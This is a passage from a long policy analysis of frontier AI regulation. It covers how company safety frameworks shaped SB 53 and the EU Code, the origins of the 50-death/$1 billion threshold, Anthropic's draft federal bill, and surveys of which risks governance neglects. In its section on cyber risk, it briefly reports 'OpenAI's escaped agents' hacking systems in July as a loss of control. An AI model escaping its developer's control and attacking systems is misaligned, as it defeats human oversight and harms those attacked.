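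In the same endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. In February 2026 it recalled that it had hoped from the start that policies like its own would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws", and it cited SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code as results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation around the world. Both organizations have a stake in this account, Anthropic because it is describing its own influence and GovAI because its researchers helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Still, it is hard to imagine a law requiring companies to publish safety frameworks if no company had ever published one.

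Leading companies' future practices can also become part of the standard that regulators apply to all of them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and the Code calls for a framework that is "state-of-the-art".

Companies, in turn, adopt legal wording. OpenAI's compliance framework defines loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the European wording, and adds California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. Its definitions of cyber and CBRN risk nearly match those in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template based mainly on the Code. A developer using the template would review many kinds of risk, including economic security and concentration of power, but would always select the Code's four for further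 assessment.

Manipulation is the clearest case of a law changing a company's list. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, but manipulation is now back in one of its frameworks, most likely because the Code requires it. The change has had little practical effect so far. OpenAI has set no levels for manipulation, describes its approach as "exploratory", and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

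A company can also keep its voluntary promises separate from those the law can enforce. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025 and was the first major developer to detail its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. It had previously committed to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Because the compliance framework is a separate document, Anthropic could make this change without amending its promises under SB 53.

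It makes sense to let developers write the technical parts, because tests go out of date within months and a legislature could not revise them quickly enough. Publication also makes it harder for a company to drop a commitment quietly, which is one of Anthropic's arguments for the law. But each company then sets the standard by which regulators will judge it, although it cannot remove a danger that the law names. The list of dangers is therefore the hardest part of the arrangement to change, even though it rests on a judgement about what matters as well as on technical knowledge.

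### Whether the list spread because it was right

Companies and lawmakers may have settled on the same dangers because these are the gravest ones. Recent evidence on cyberattacks strongly supports this explanation. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model might reach "high", the second-highest level in its framework.

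In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the highest level, "critical", for its forthcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that the company later confirmed Astra had reached that level and at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The hacking by OpenAI's escaped agents in July involved both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

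In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues forecast a list of dangers, and their forecast about cyberattacks came true within about three years. That makes it hard to dismiss the list as marketing by companies that wanted their products to sound powerful.

The evidence supports the forecast less well on weapons. Anthropic's laboratory evidence on biological weapons is still ambiguous, and the case for including nuclear weapons is weaker. OpenAI explains in its compliance framework that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, specialised equipment and fissile material, all of which are hard to obtain. The company mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and its voluntary policy treats nuclear and radiological threats only as a subject for research. Both SB 53 and the EU Code nevertheless include nuclear weapons, probably because officials have long grouped chemical,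 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as "CBRN" and the drafters adopted the whole group.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattack, although Amodei considers that risk proven. The company leaves it out because it reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles other risks elsewhere. The list therefore depends partly on a judgement about how severe a harm must be, which no test of a model could settle.

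The evidence also depends on which dangers the companies study. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but not yet from manipulation, so it will keep learning more about the first three. It also requires a tracked risk to be measurable, so a danger without a good test stays off the list, and developers then have less reason to build that test.

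*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives examples of what a fixed list of dangers can miss. The frameworks have clear triggers within each category of danger, but none for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for serious psychological harm among vulnerable people who use a model for long periods. Mengesha reasons from scenarios without measuring how likely they are. Companies also address some of these harms through usage rules and monitoring. But without a trigger in its framework, a developer has not set in advance the point at which such harm would require it to add safeguards or hold back a model.

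## Tracing the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion

SB 53 names the same dangers as the company frameworks, but it also sets a threshold for how much harm counts, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. California's legislators arrived at this threshold over two bills. In 2026 Anthropic copied it into a draft federal bill but used it for a different purpose, which caused an uproar.

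### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version of the first, SB 1047, which defined a model as having a "hazardous capability" if it made certain harms significantly easier to cause. These harms included a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that led to "mass casualties", at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

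The Assembly passed the bill in August 2024 by 41 votes to 9 (Fortune, 2024). According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, the drafters were by then calling these outcomes "critical harms", and one entry on the list combined the two measures: "mass casualties or at least $500 million" in damage. The list gave no number for mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

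The threshold first specifies a number of casualties in SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, lists more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, lists 50 deaths, but the Attorney General was still to receive the incident reports. The September amendments assigned those reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so legislators had halved the number before those amendments.

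| Text | People | Damage | Effect of reaching the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed (2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Developer may not release a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Developer must disclose how it manages the risk |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Developer must disclose how it manages the risk |
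| Anthropic's federal draft (October 2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Government may ask a court to block the model |

Halving the casualty threshold brought more risks into the law, but other edits to the same definition took risks out. The July text covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final text covers only harm from a single incident. The July text also counted any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks that a criminal directs with the model's help. Legislators also excluded falls in share value. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the tighter definitions and new exemptions among the changes made to meet opponents'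 concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores's RAISE Act was already similar to the final version of California's SB 53 when it reached Governor Kathy Hochul, according to MultiState (2025), which noted that she could request amendments that might bring the two laws closer together. The March 2026 amendment did bring them closer. Anthropic took part directly in Illinois, which passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei wrote in early December that the company had played a key role in passing what he considers the strongest such law in the country. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries his post in Chinese translation.

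### Three cases

A risk must meet several conditions to fall under SB 53's definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, the model must contribute materially to the harm, the harm must exceed one of the two figures and come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the things the act names. Three invented cases show how much each condition excludes.

Suppose a small group uses a frontier model's expert help to make a pathogen, releases it in a railway station and kills 60 people. The attack meets every condition if the model did more than repeat information already public in much the same form. Under the July figure, the attack would have counted only if at least 41 other people had been seriously injured.

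If a model that runs a chemical plant miscalculates a pressure and the explosion kills 60 people, the accident is as sudden and as deadly as the attack on the station. But nobody made a weapon or launched a cyberattack, the model did not evade anyone's control, and a miscalculation is hardly murder or assault. The developer therefore has no duty under SB 53 to assess the risk of such an accident.

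In the second case, investigators link a chatbot to 60 suicides over two years. The total exceeds 50, but each death is a separate incident with one victim. The July wording might have let a regulator treat the chatbot's conduct towards all 60 users as one course of conduct, but 60 deaths would have fallen short of its threshold of 100. Even with 101 deaths, the regulator would have had to show that the chatbot had one of the bill's "dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to commit a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention.

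In the third case, lenders use a frontier model that overcharges a million borrowers by $2,000 each because of their ethnicity. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold. A million separate loan decisions look more like a million incidents than one, though a lawyer might argue that one faulty model is one incident. Discriminatory pricing is also not one of the named causes. If the same model, acting without oversight, had stolen $2,000 from each of a million bank accounts in one operation, the victims would have lost the same amount and the loss would have counted.

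Lowering the threshold to ten deaths or $10 million would still exclude the explosion, the suicides and the overcharging, because the conditions on incident and cause rule out harms of these kinds at any number. The argument over whether 50 deaths is too high therefore matters less for such harms than it seems.

There are practical reasons for these conditions. A developer can test before release whether a model helps with a pathogen, but would struggle to predict how many suicides a chatbot will contribute to across millions of conversations. The single-incident rule also means that no one has to decide which scattered harms to add together. These reasons explain the explosion less well, since it is one event and engineers routinely assess such accidents.

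SB 53 uses the 50-person figure mainly to define which disasters a large developer must plan for and write about. Developers must also report certain critical safety incidents after they happen, including any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

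### Reporting a risk and blocking a model

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that asked Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. The company then turned the framework into draft legislation and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm above California's two figures, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal judge in Washington, and no other department or agency could suspend the model, according to TechSpot's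 *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Under a disclosure law, a company need not write about a risk below the threshold, and the government keeps its full power over the model. In Anthropic's draft, the same figure limited what the government could do, so a risk of 40 deaths would have given Commerce no grounds to ask for a blocking order. SB 1047 had also used a threshold to keep models off the market, but it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. Anthropic's draft would have let the developer release the model until the government won in court.

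The word "imminent" made the test even harder to meet. SB 53's definition requires only that a risk be foreseeable and material. An evaluator might show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but not know of anyone who is about to try. That risk is plainly foreseeable, but a judge could doubt that it is imminent.

Some of the press criticized the number itself. TechSpot joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage apparently "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) relayed critics' complaint that technology firms would be dictating acceptable body counts. Any numerical threshold is open to jokes about harm just below it, and California's had been in place for a year without causing this kind of anger.

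Specialists were more worried about what the government would have to prove. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.

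Calvin's comparison has a real precedent. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public, according to LawAI. Commerce did not first have to persuade a judge that more than 50 people were in imminent danger. Hashim also considers the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, although he prefers the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research.

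### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the company had "pulled directly" from California law for its risk threshold. He added that the threshold did not remove companies' liability or restrict the government's other tools, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that a national standard would be as strong as possible.

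Cimino was right about the two figures, but California had not paired them with a requirement that the harm be imminent or with a court order. He also wrote that other tools, including export controls, would survive. That is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspension by any other agency, because in the Fable case an export control had amounted to a suspension.

Cimino compared the proposed procedure for blocking a model to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He argued that the power to block needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz replied that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, where a regulator can weigh costs against benefits, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent. He wanted the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also called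 the thresholds a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher, and argued that events such as the hacking of Hugging Face had shifted the balance. An identical attack would still reach the threshold only if it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

The only firm promise of revision concerned the clause that would override state laws. Stanciuc reported that Cimino called its wording "not precise enough". In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for that clause and for packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill. He wrote that he had not read the text himself because it was never meant as a serious attempt to pass a law. He was unsure whether Anthropic would draft new legislative language, and he gave no new casualty figure.

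He did defend the role of the courts, arguing that an agency that can block models at will doesn't need a careful procedure and may approve more than it should, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. He concluded that a rule that sounds lenient can be strict in practice. This is a fair argument for making Commerce give reasons, but a weaker one for requiring proof of imminent mass harm before Commerce can act, since an agency could be just as rigorous in proving a lesser danger. Anthropic probably chose a court deliberately, even if it wrote the rest hastily. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl, reports that Anthropic had objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power in another bill.

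### Where the number came from

The four tests of influence give a less clear result for this threshold than for the term "frontier AI". Public warnings of catastrophe came before both Californian bills, but the 2023 extinction statement contains no figure, and fear of human extinction doesn't explain why the threshold is 50 deaths rather than 500. The wording is easier to trace, since SB 53 took its language on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime from SB 1047, and Anthropic's draft took the two figures from SB 53, as Cimino confirmed.

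Amodei's post describes the company's access to the drafters in unusual detail. He spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047, wrote alternative structures for it, discussed them with the bill's proponents and drafted most of the letter that proposed amendments. For SB 53, Anthropic prepared an earlier and stronger draft, which he describes as one input to the bill. The company also commented on the draft report of the governor's working group, saying it looked forward to "helping shape California's approach". Amodei does not say whether the earlier draft of SB 53 contained a casualty figure, so his account shows that Anthropic had a way to influence the bill but does not establish that the figure came from the company.

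The working group's report does not explain the final figure either. Senator Scott Wiener credited the group's recommendations for the bill's new provisions in a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. But the group had finished its report on 17 June, and the bill still set the threshold at 100 casualties in July, so something else must have prompted the change to 50.

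Bargaining is the most likely explanation. Amodei writes that the legislators behind SB 53 had to compromise until at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. Such compromises fit the narrower causes and the single-incident rule, but a company seeking a weaker law is unlikely to have asked for a lower number of deaths. Legislators may have offered safety groups the lower number in return for accepting the tighter conditions, though this is a guess.

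The figures do not appear to have been calculated. When the bill's threshold fell from 100 people to 50 and the damage figure stayed at $1 billion, the damage treated as equivalent to each casualty rose from $10 million to $20 million. Drafters with a settled view of how lives compare with property would have changed both figures or neither.

Anthropic wrote the federal draft itself. Cimino defended the draft's threshold as an existing standard in California law, but did not mention that Anthropic had supplied one of the drafts behind that law. As with the 10^26 compute threshold, the drafters could cite an earlier legal text instead of giving reasons for the number.

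## Which risks are left out

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and CSET set out to measure what AI governance as a whole leaves out, which the gaps in SB 53 do not show. They had a language model read more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents in the AGORA archive. CSET announced the latest results in April 2026 in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

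### What the documents cover

According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers in a pilot study of six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. The model gives each document one of three scores for each of 24 risks. "No coverage" means the document never mentions the risk. "Minimal" means it has at most a few sentences on the risk and no specific measures. "Good" means it describes explicit measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

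According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, the risks that most documents cover are weak security in AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness (unreliable performance), loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents cover AI welfare (the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient) and multi-agent risks, such as collusion or chains of failures among interacting AI systems. Coverage is also among the lowest for the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. The high score for governance failure is probably an error, because the model tends to label documents as covering this risk wherever they use the language of governance. An earlier version of the initiative's *AI Governance Map* told readers not to rely on that score.

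*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 American federal documents, proposed and enacted, dating from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Of these, 49 percent mention weak security in AI systems, 6 percent mention environmental harm, 3 percent mention concentration of power and none mention AI welfare. Many of the mentions are brief. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it set out explicit measures.

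These figures count every document equally, regardless of legal force. A section of a flood-monitoring act that creates a hydrology fellowship and lists AI as a possible research topic counts as much as a major executive order. The set also ends before the hacking incidents of July 2026, so the share of documents that covers cyberattacks is probably larger now.

AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Hung and colleagues find that finance has the widest gap of any sector between how vulnerable experts consider it and how often the documents mention it. But financial firms are heavily regulated, and fraud laws still apply when a firm uses AI to defraud its customers.

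### What experts consider most dangerous

How much low coverage matters depends on how serious the neglected risks are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks in late 2025. The researchers used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers.

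The experts estimated how likely each risk in their own field was to cause each of five levels of harm by 2030. They made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and another assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

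The experts put the chance of catastrophe if nothing changes at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 percent for concentration of power. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also covers accidents and systems that pursue the wrong goals. With pragmatic efforts, the chance stayed above 10 percent for five risks, including concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

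The table sets these estimates beside the federal documents.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Documents with explicit measures | Experts' estimate of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 | 5–10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 | 5–10% |
| Competitive race between developers or states | 251 (37%) | 41 | 7% |
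| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 | 5–10% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 | 5–10% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 (16%) | 48 | 12% |
| Discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 36 (5%) | 7 | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 | 11% |
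| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2%) | 0 | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 | 5–10% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | Not comparable |

Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, and concentration of power came second, chosen by 23.5 percent. But 48 federal documents contain explicit measures against weapons and cyberattacks, while only one contains explicit measures against concentration of power.

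The percentages deserve less weight than the ranking. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. A fall in employment could also cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so similar percentages for unemployment and weapons may describe very different events.

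The survey has gaps too. It had no category for harm to AI systems, so its results can't show whether governments are right to ignore AI welfare. Most of its experts (79 percent) were from Europe or North America. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither warnings of extinction nor the usual focus on immediate harms properly describes what AI may do to the global South.

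Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, so a legislature that focuses on weapons might be choosing the danger it can do the most to reduce. But the experts expected pragmatic efforts to lower the chance of catastrophe from concentration of power too, from 18 percent to 11 percent.

### Which rules have the gaps

Discrimination appears in more than twice as many of the federal documents as AI that pursues its own goals, the danger behind many warnings of extinction. Loss of privacy also appears more often than weapons and cyberattacks. These findings do not support the complaint that AI governance is preoccupied with catastrophe. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, most documents in the larger set address AI systems in general and put little emphasis on frontier models.

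Recent state laws fit the same pattern. In April 2026 the law firm Orrick counted 13 states that had enacted or substantially updated AI laws since its previous newsletter (*AI Law Center*). The laws covered companion chatbots, deepfakes and the use of AI in health insurance, among other subjects.

Laws on frontier models and the company frameworks that preceded them focus on a short list of risks, namely weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) compares 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies, chosen partly for their relevance to frontier AI. It scores each on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. Of the eight groups of risks, alignment and control averaged highest, at 1.04, and economic risks lowest, at 0.30. Anthropic's voluntary policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3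 on economic risks, where Google DeepMind's framework scored 0.

Loss of control ranks near the top in Franklin's comparison and near the bottom in the federal documents, probably in large part because Franklin selected texts about frontier AI. The overall average of 0.64 means less than it seems to, because a law that dealt perfectly with one risk and sensibly ignored the other 28 would average only about 0.1. The scores are also one person's judgement.

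Whether a risk has been left out depends on which rules are counted. SB 53 leaves out discrimination, but American AI policy as a whole covers it. Labour, the environment and concentration of power get little coverage in either the frontier rules or the wider body of AI documents. If warnings of catastrophe had pushed these three risks aside, the gap should be mainly in the frontier rules, where the warnings had the most influence. The gap is just as wide elsewhere, which suggests another cause.

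Franklin's explanation is that officials and companies write rules where they already have suitable tools, such as safety tests and disclosure requirements. Hung and colleagues similarly find more coverage of risks that match established regulatory categories. TechTarget, a technology news site, adds that it is easier to make someone responsible for a security threat than for labour disruption or concentrated power. Franklin's explanation is persuasive but unproven. Hung and colleagues do not break their figures down by year, so their figures don't show whether the shares changed after the 2023 warnings.

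### Concentration of power

Hardly any rules cover the risk of concentrated power, although Gebru, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Altman have all warned about it. Few dangers have drawn warnings from more famous people, so this omission is the hardest to reconcile with the theory that prominent voices set the categories.

Concentration of power is left out partly because no test of a model can detect it. An evaluator can measure how well a model finds software vulnerabilities or persuades voters, but the result would be the same whether one company had the only copy or a thousand companies had one each. The experts in the Delphi study attributed the danger to economies of scale in computing, to advantages that grow with access to the best models, and to the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards in a model cannot resolve such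 problems, and that competition policy, labour protections and other governance arrangements should address them.

Competition law covers part of the danger. American antitrust law lets the government challenge mergers and act against firms that gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means, but a firm that dominates a market because its product is better isn't breaking the law. Antitrust also does little about political power. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that states and economies have so far depended on people's labour and consent, and that strikes, consumer choice and votes may lose their force as AI replaces human work.

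### Jobs and wages

Concerns about workers have had prominent backers too, including the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, trade unions and Amodei.

A test before release can show that a model processes insurance claims as accurately as a clerk. One insurer might then dismiss half its clerks, while another keeps them all and settles claims faster. The effect on wages depends on how many employers adopt such models and whether the dismissed clerks find other work. The developer doesn't control these things and can't observe them before release. Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies' models can do the same job. SB 53 would probably not count lost wages, however large, because its financial threshold refers to property.

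Labour law deals with some of the consequences of job losses. In the United States, the federal WARN Act requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wages for a time. Both apply whether or not AI caused the layoff, so workers do not have to prove that it did, but officials also learn little about AI's part in the losses. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment and the management of workers as high-risk uses of AI, although the duties attached to that category have yet to take effect. Those duties concern how an employer treats applicants and staff, not how many people it employs.

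Amodei's preference for leaving job loss to tax and employment policy is therefore reasonable, as long as someone makes that policy. Only seven of the 684 federal documents up to January 2026 set out explicit measures on inequality and job quality.

### Energy, water and emissions

Company heads have said less about AI's environmental harms. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, argues in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that AI governance should include energy and environmental policy. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that people who write about superintelligence tend to ignore the environment. One of their examples is an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, which covers autocracy, new weapons and races for resources in space, but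 not the ecological damage from data centres.

Müller and Spielkamp also quote Hassabis, who said in August 2025 that AI would need a lot of energy but that its benefits, even for the climate alone, would "far outweigh the energy costs". If he is right, environmental harm is a reason to build AI faster. But a town whose water supply a data centre is using would still be harmed if those benefits came late or didn't reach it.

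Environmental harm is easier to measure than the other two, but it has to be measured at the data centre. If training a model takes 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, it produces 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 2,500 tonnes on one that emits 50 grams. The resulting models would be identical and would score the same on every test of dangerous capabilities. Water use also depends on the data centre, through its cooling system and the local climate.

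General environmental law already applies to power stations and large buildings, including those built for AI. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy use, but does not limit it. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government is speeding up environmental clearances for AI infrastructure. Existing laws are a weaker reason to leave a risk out of AI rules when the government is relaxing those laws for AI.

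### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The reply *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line. Many critics share the editors' worry that dramatic warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third involved Americans, and the second was split evenly between Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation,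 or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

In the first experiment, the headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, which is the opposite of crowding out. In the third and largest experiment, the effect on immediate harms was smaller and no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

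In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment found no such effect.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, accepts the finding but objects that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more substantial criticism that, although the experiments count against distraction in individuals, they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This limit is serious because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a committee has limited time, and any it spends on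 biological weapons is unavailable for hiring software.

Public opinion may still limit what institutions do, and people seem to respond more to harms close to home. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the subject is lost jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Coxon's post in September 2026 mobilised Congress within hours but did not produce a law. News coverage also includes present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that journalists emphasise tangible effects on society, such as misinformation and socioeconomic and environmental harm, more than researchers do.

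Müller and Spielkamp argue that crowding out happens in institutions. They attribute it partly to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. If the future could hold a trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, and few measures against present harms can match that. By this arithmetic, a longtermist could rank almost any extinction risk above discrimination. But a person can worry about extinction without counting future generations, since it would kill the eight billion people alive now.

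The other evidence concerns money and staff. Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and in 2022 its fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the AI Insight Forums. The placement gave a funder worried about extinction access to an influential office. But the money may not have been diverted from work on present harms, because a foundation with those worries might otherwise have spent it on preventing pandemics.

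*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar gap in a common version of the argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so draws attention away from real harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry.

To demonstrate crowding out in government, a researcher would have to find a measure against a present harm that officials dropped or delayed because of the attention to catastrophe. In planning the Bletchley summit, British officials left bias and job loss partly to a domestic white paper that made no regulatory changes. The summit cannot have caused that lack of changes, because the government published the white paper in March 2023, months before it chose the summit's agenda.

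## Which means of control are left out

Laws can limit the same danger in different ways, and how someone describes the danger usually points to one of them. Suppose attackers use an AI model to shut down a chain of hospitals. Several descriptions of the attack could be true at once. Someone who thinks the danger lies in the model will want developers to test models for hacking ability before release. Someone who blames the hospitals' dependence on a single software supplier will look to antitrust law. If the supplier cut corners because it would never have to pay for the damage, the natural remedy is liability. If it rushed because its rivals were rushing, the remedy is a slowdown that binds them all.

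In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pairs dangers with remedies. He wants compulsory tests for the dangers he locates in models. For job loss, he suggests wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. To guard against dangers from the state, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. He also fears the power of AI companies, but he does not propose antitrust action. He relies instead on the same model regulation and on internal checks such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

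People who fear the same danger can favor different remedies, though. Senator Bernie Sanders shares Amodei's fear of losing control of AI, but he would ban superintelligence outright.

### The regulators in the 2026 manifestos

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each model their proposed regulator on an existing institution. Each proposal keeps some of that institution's powers and leaves out others.

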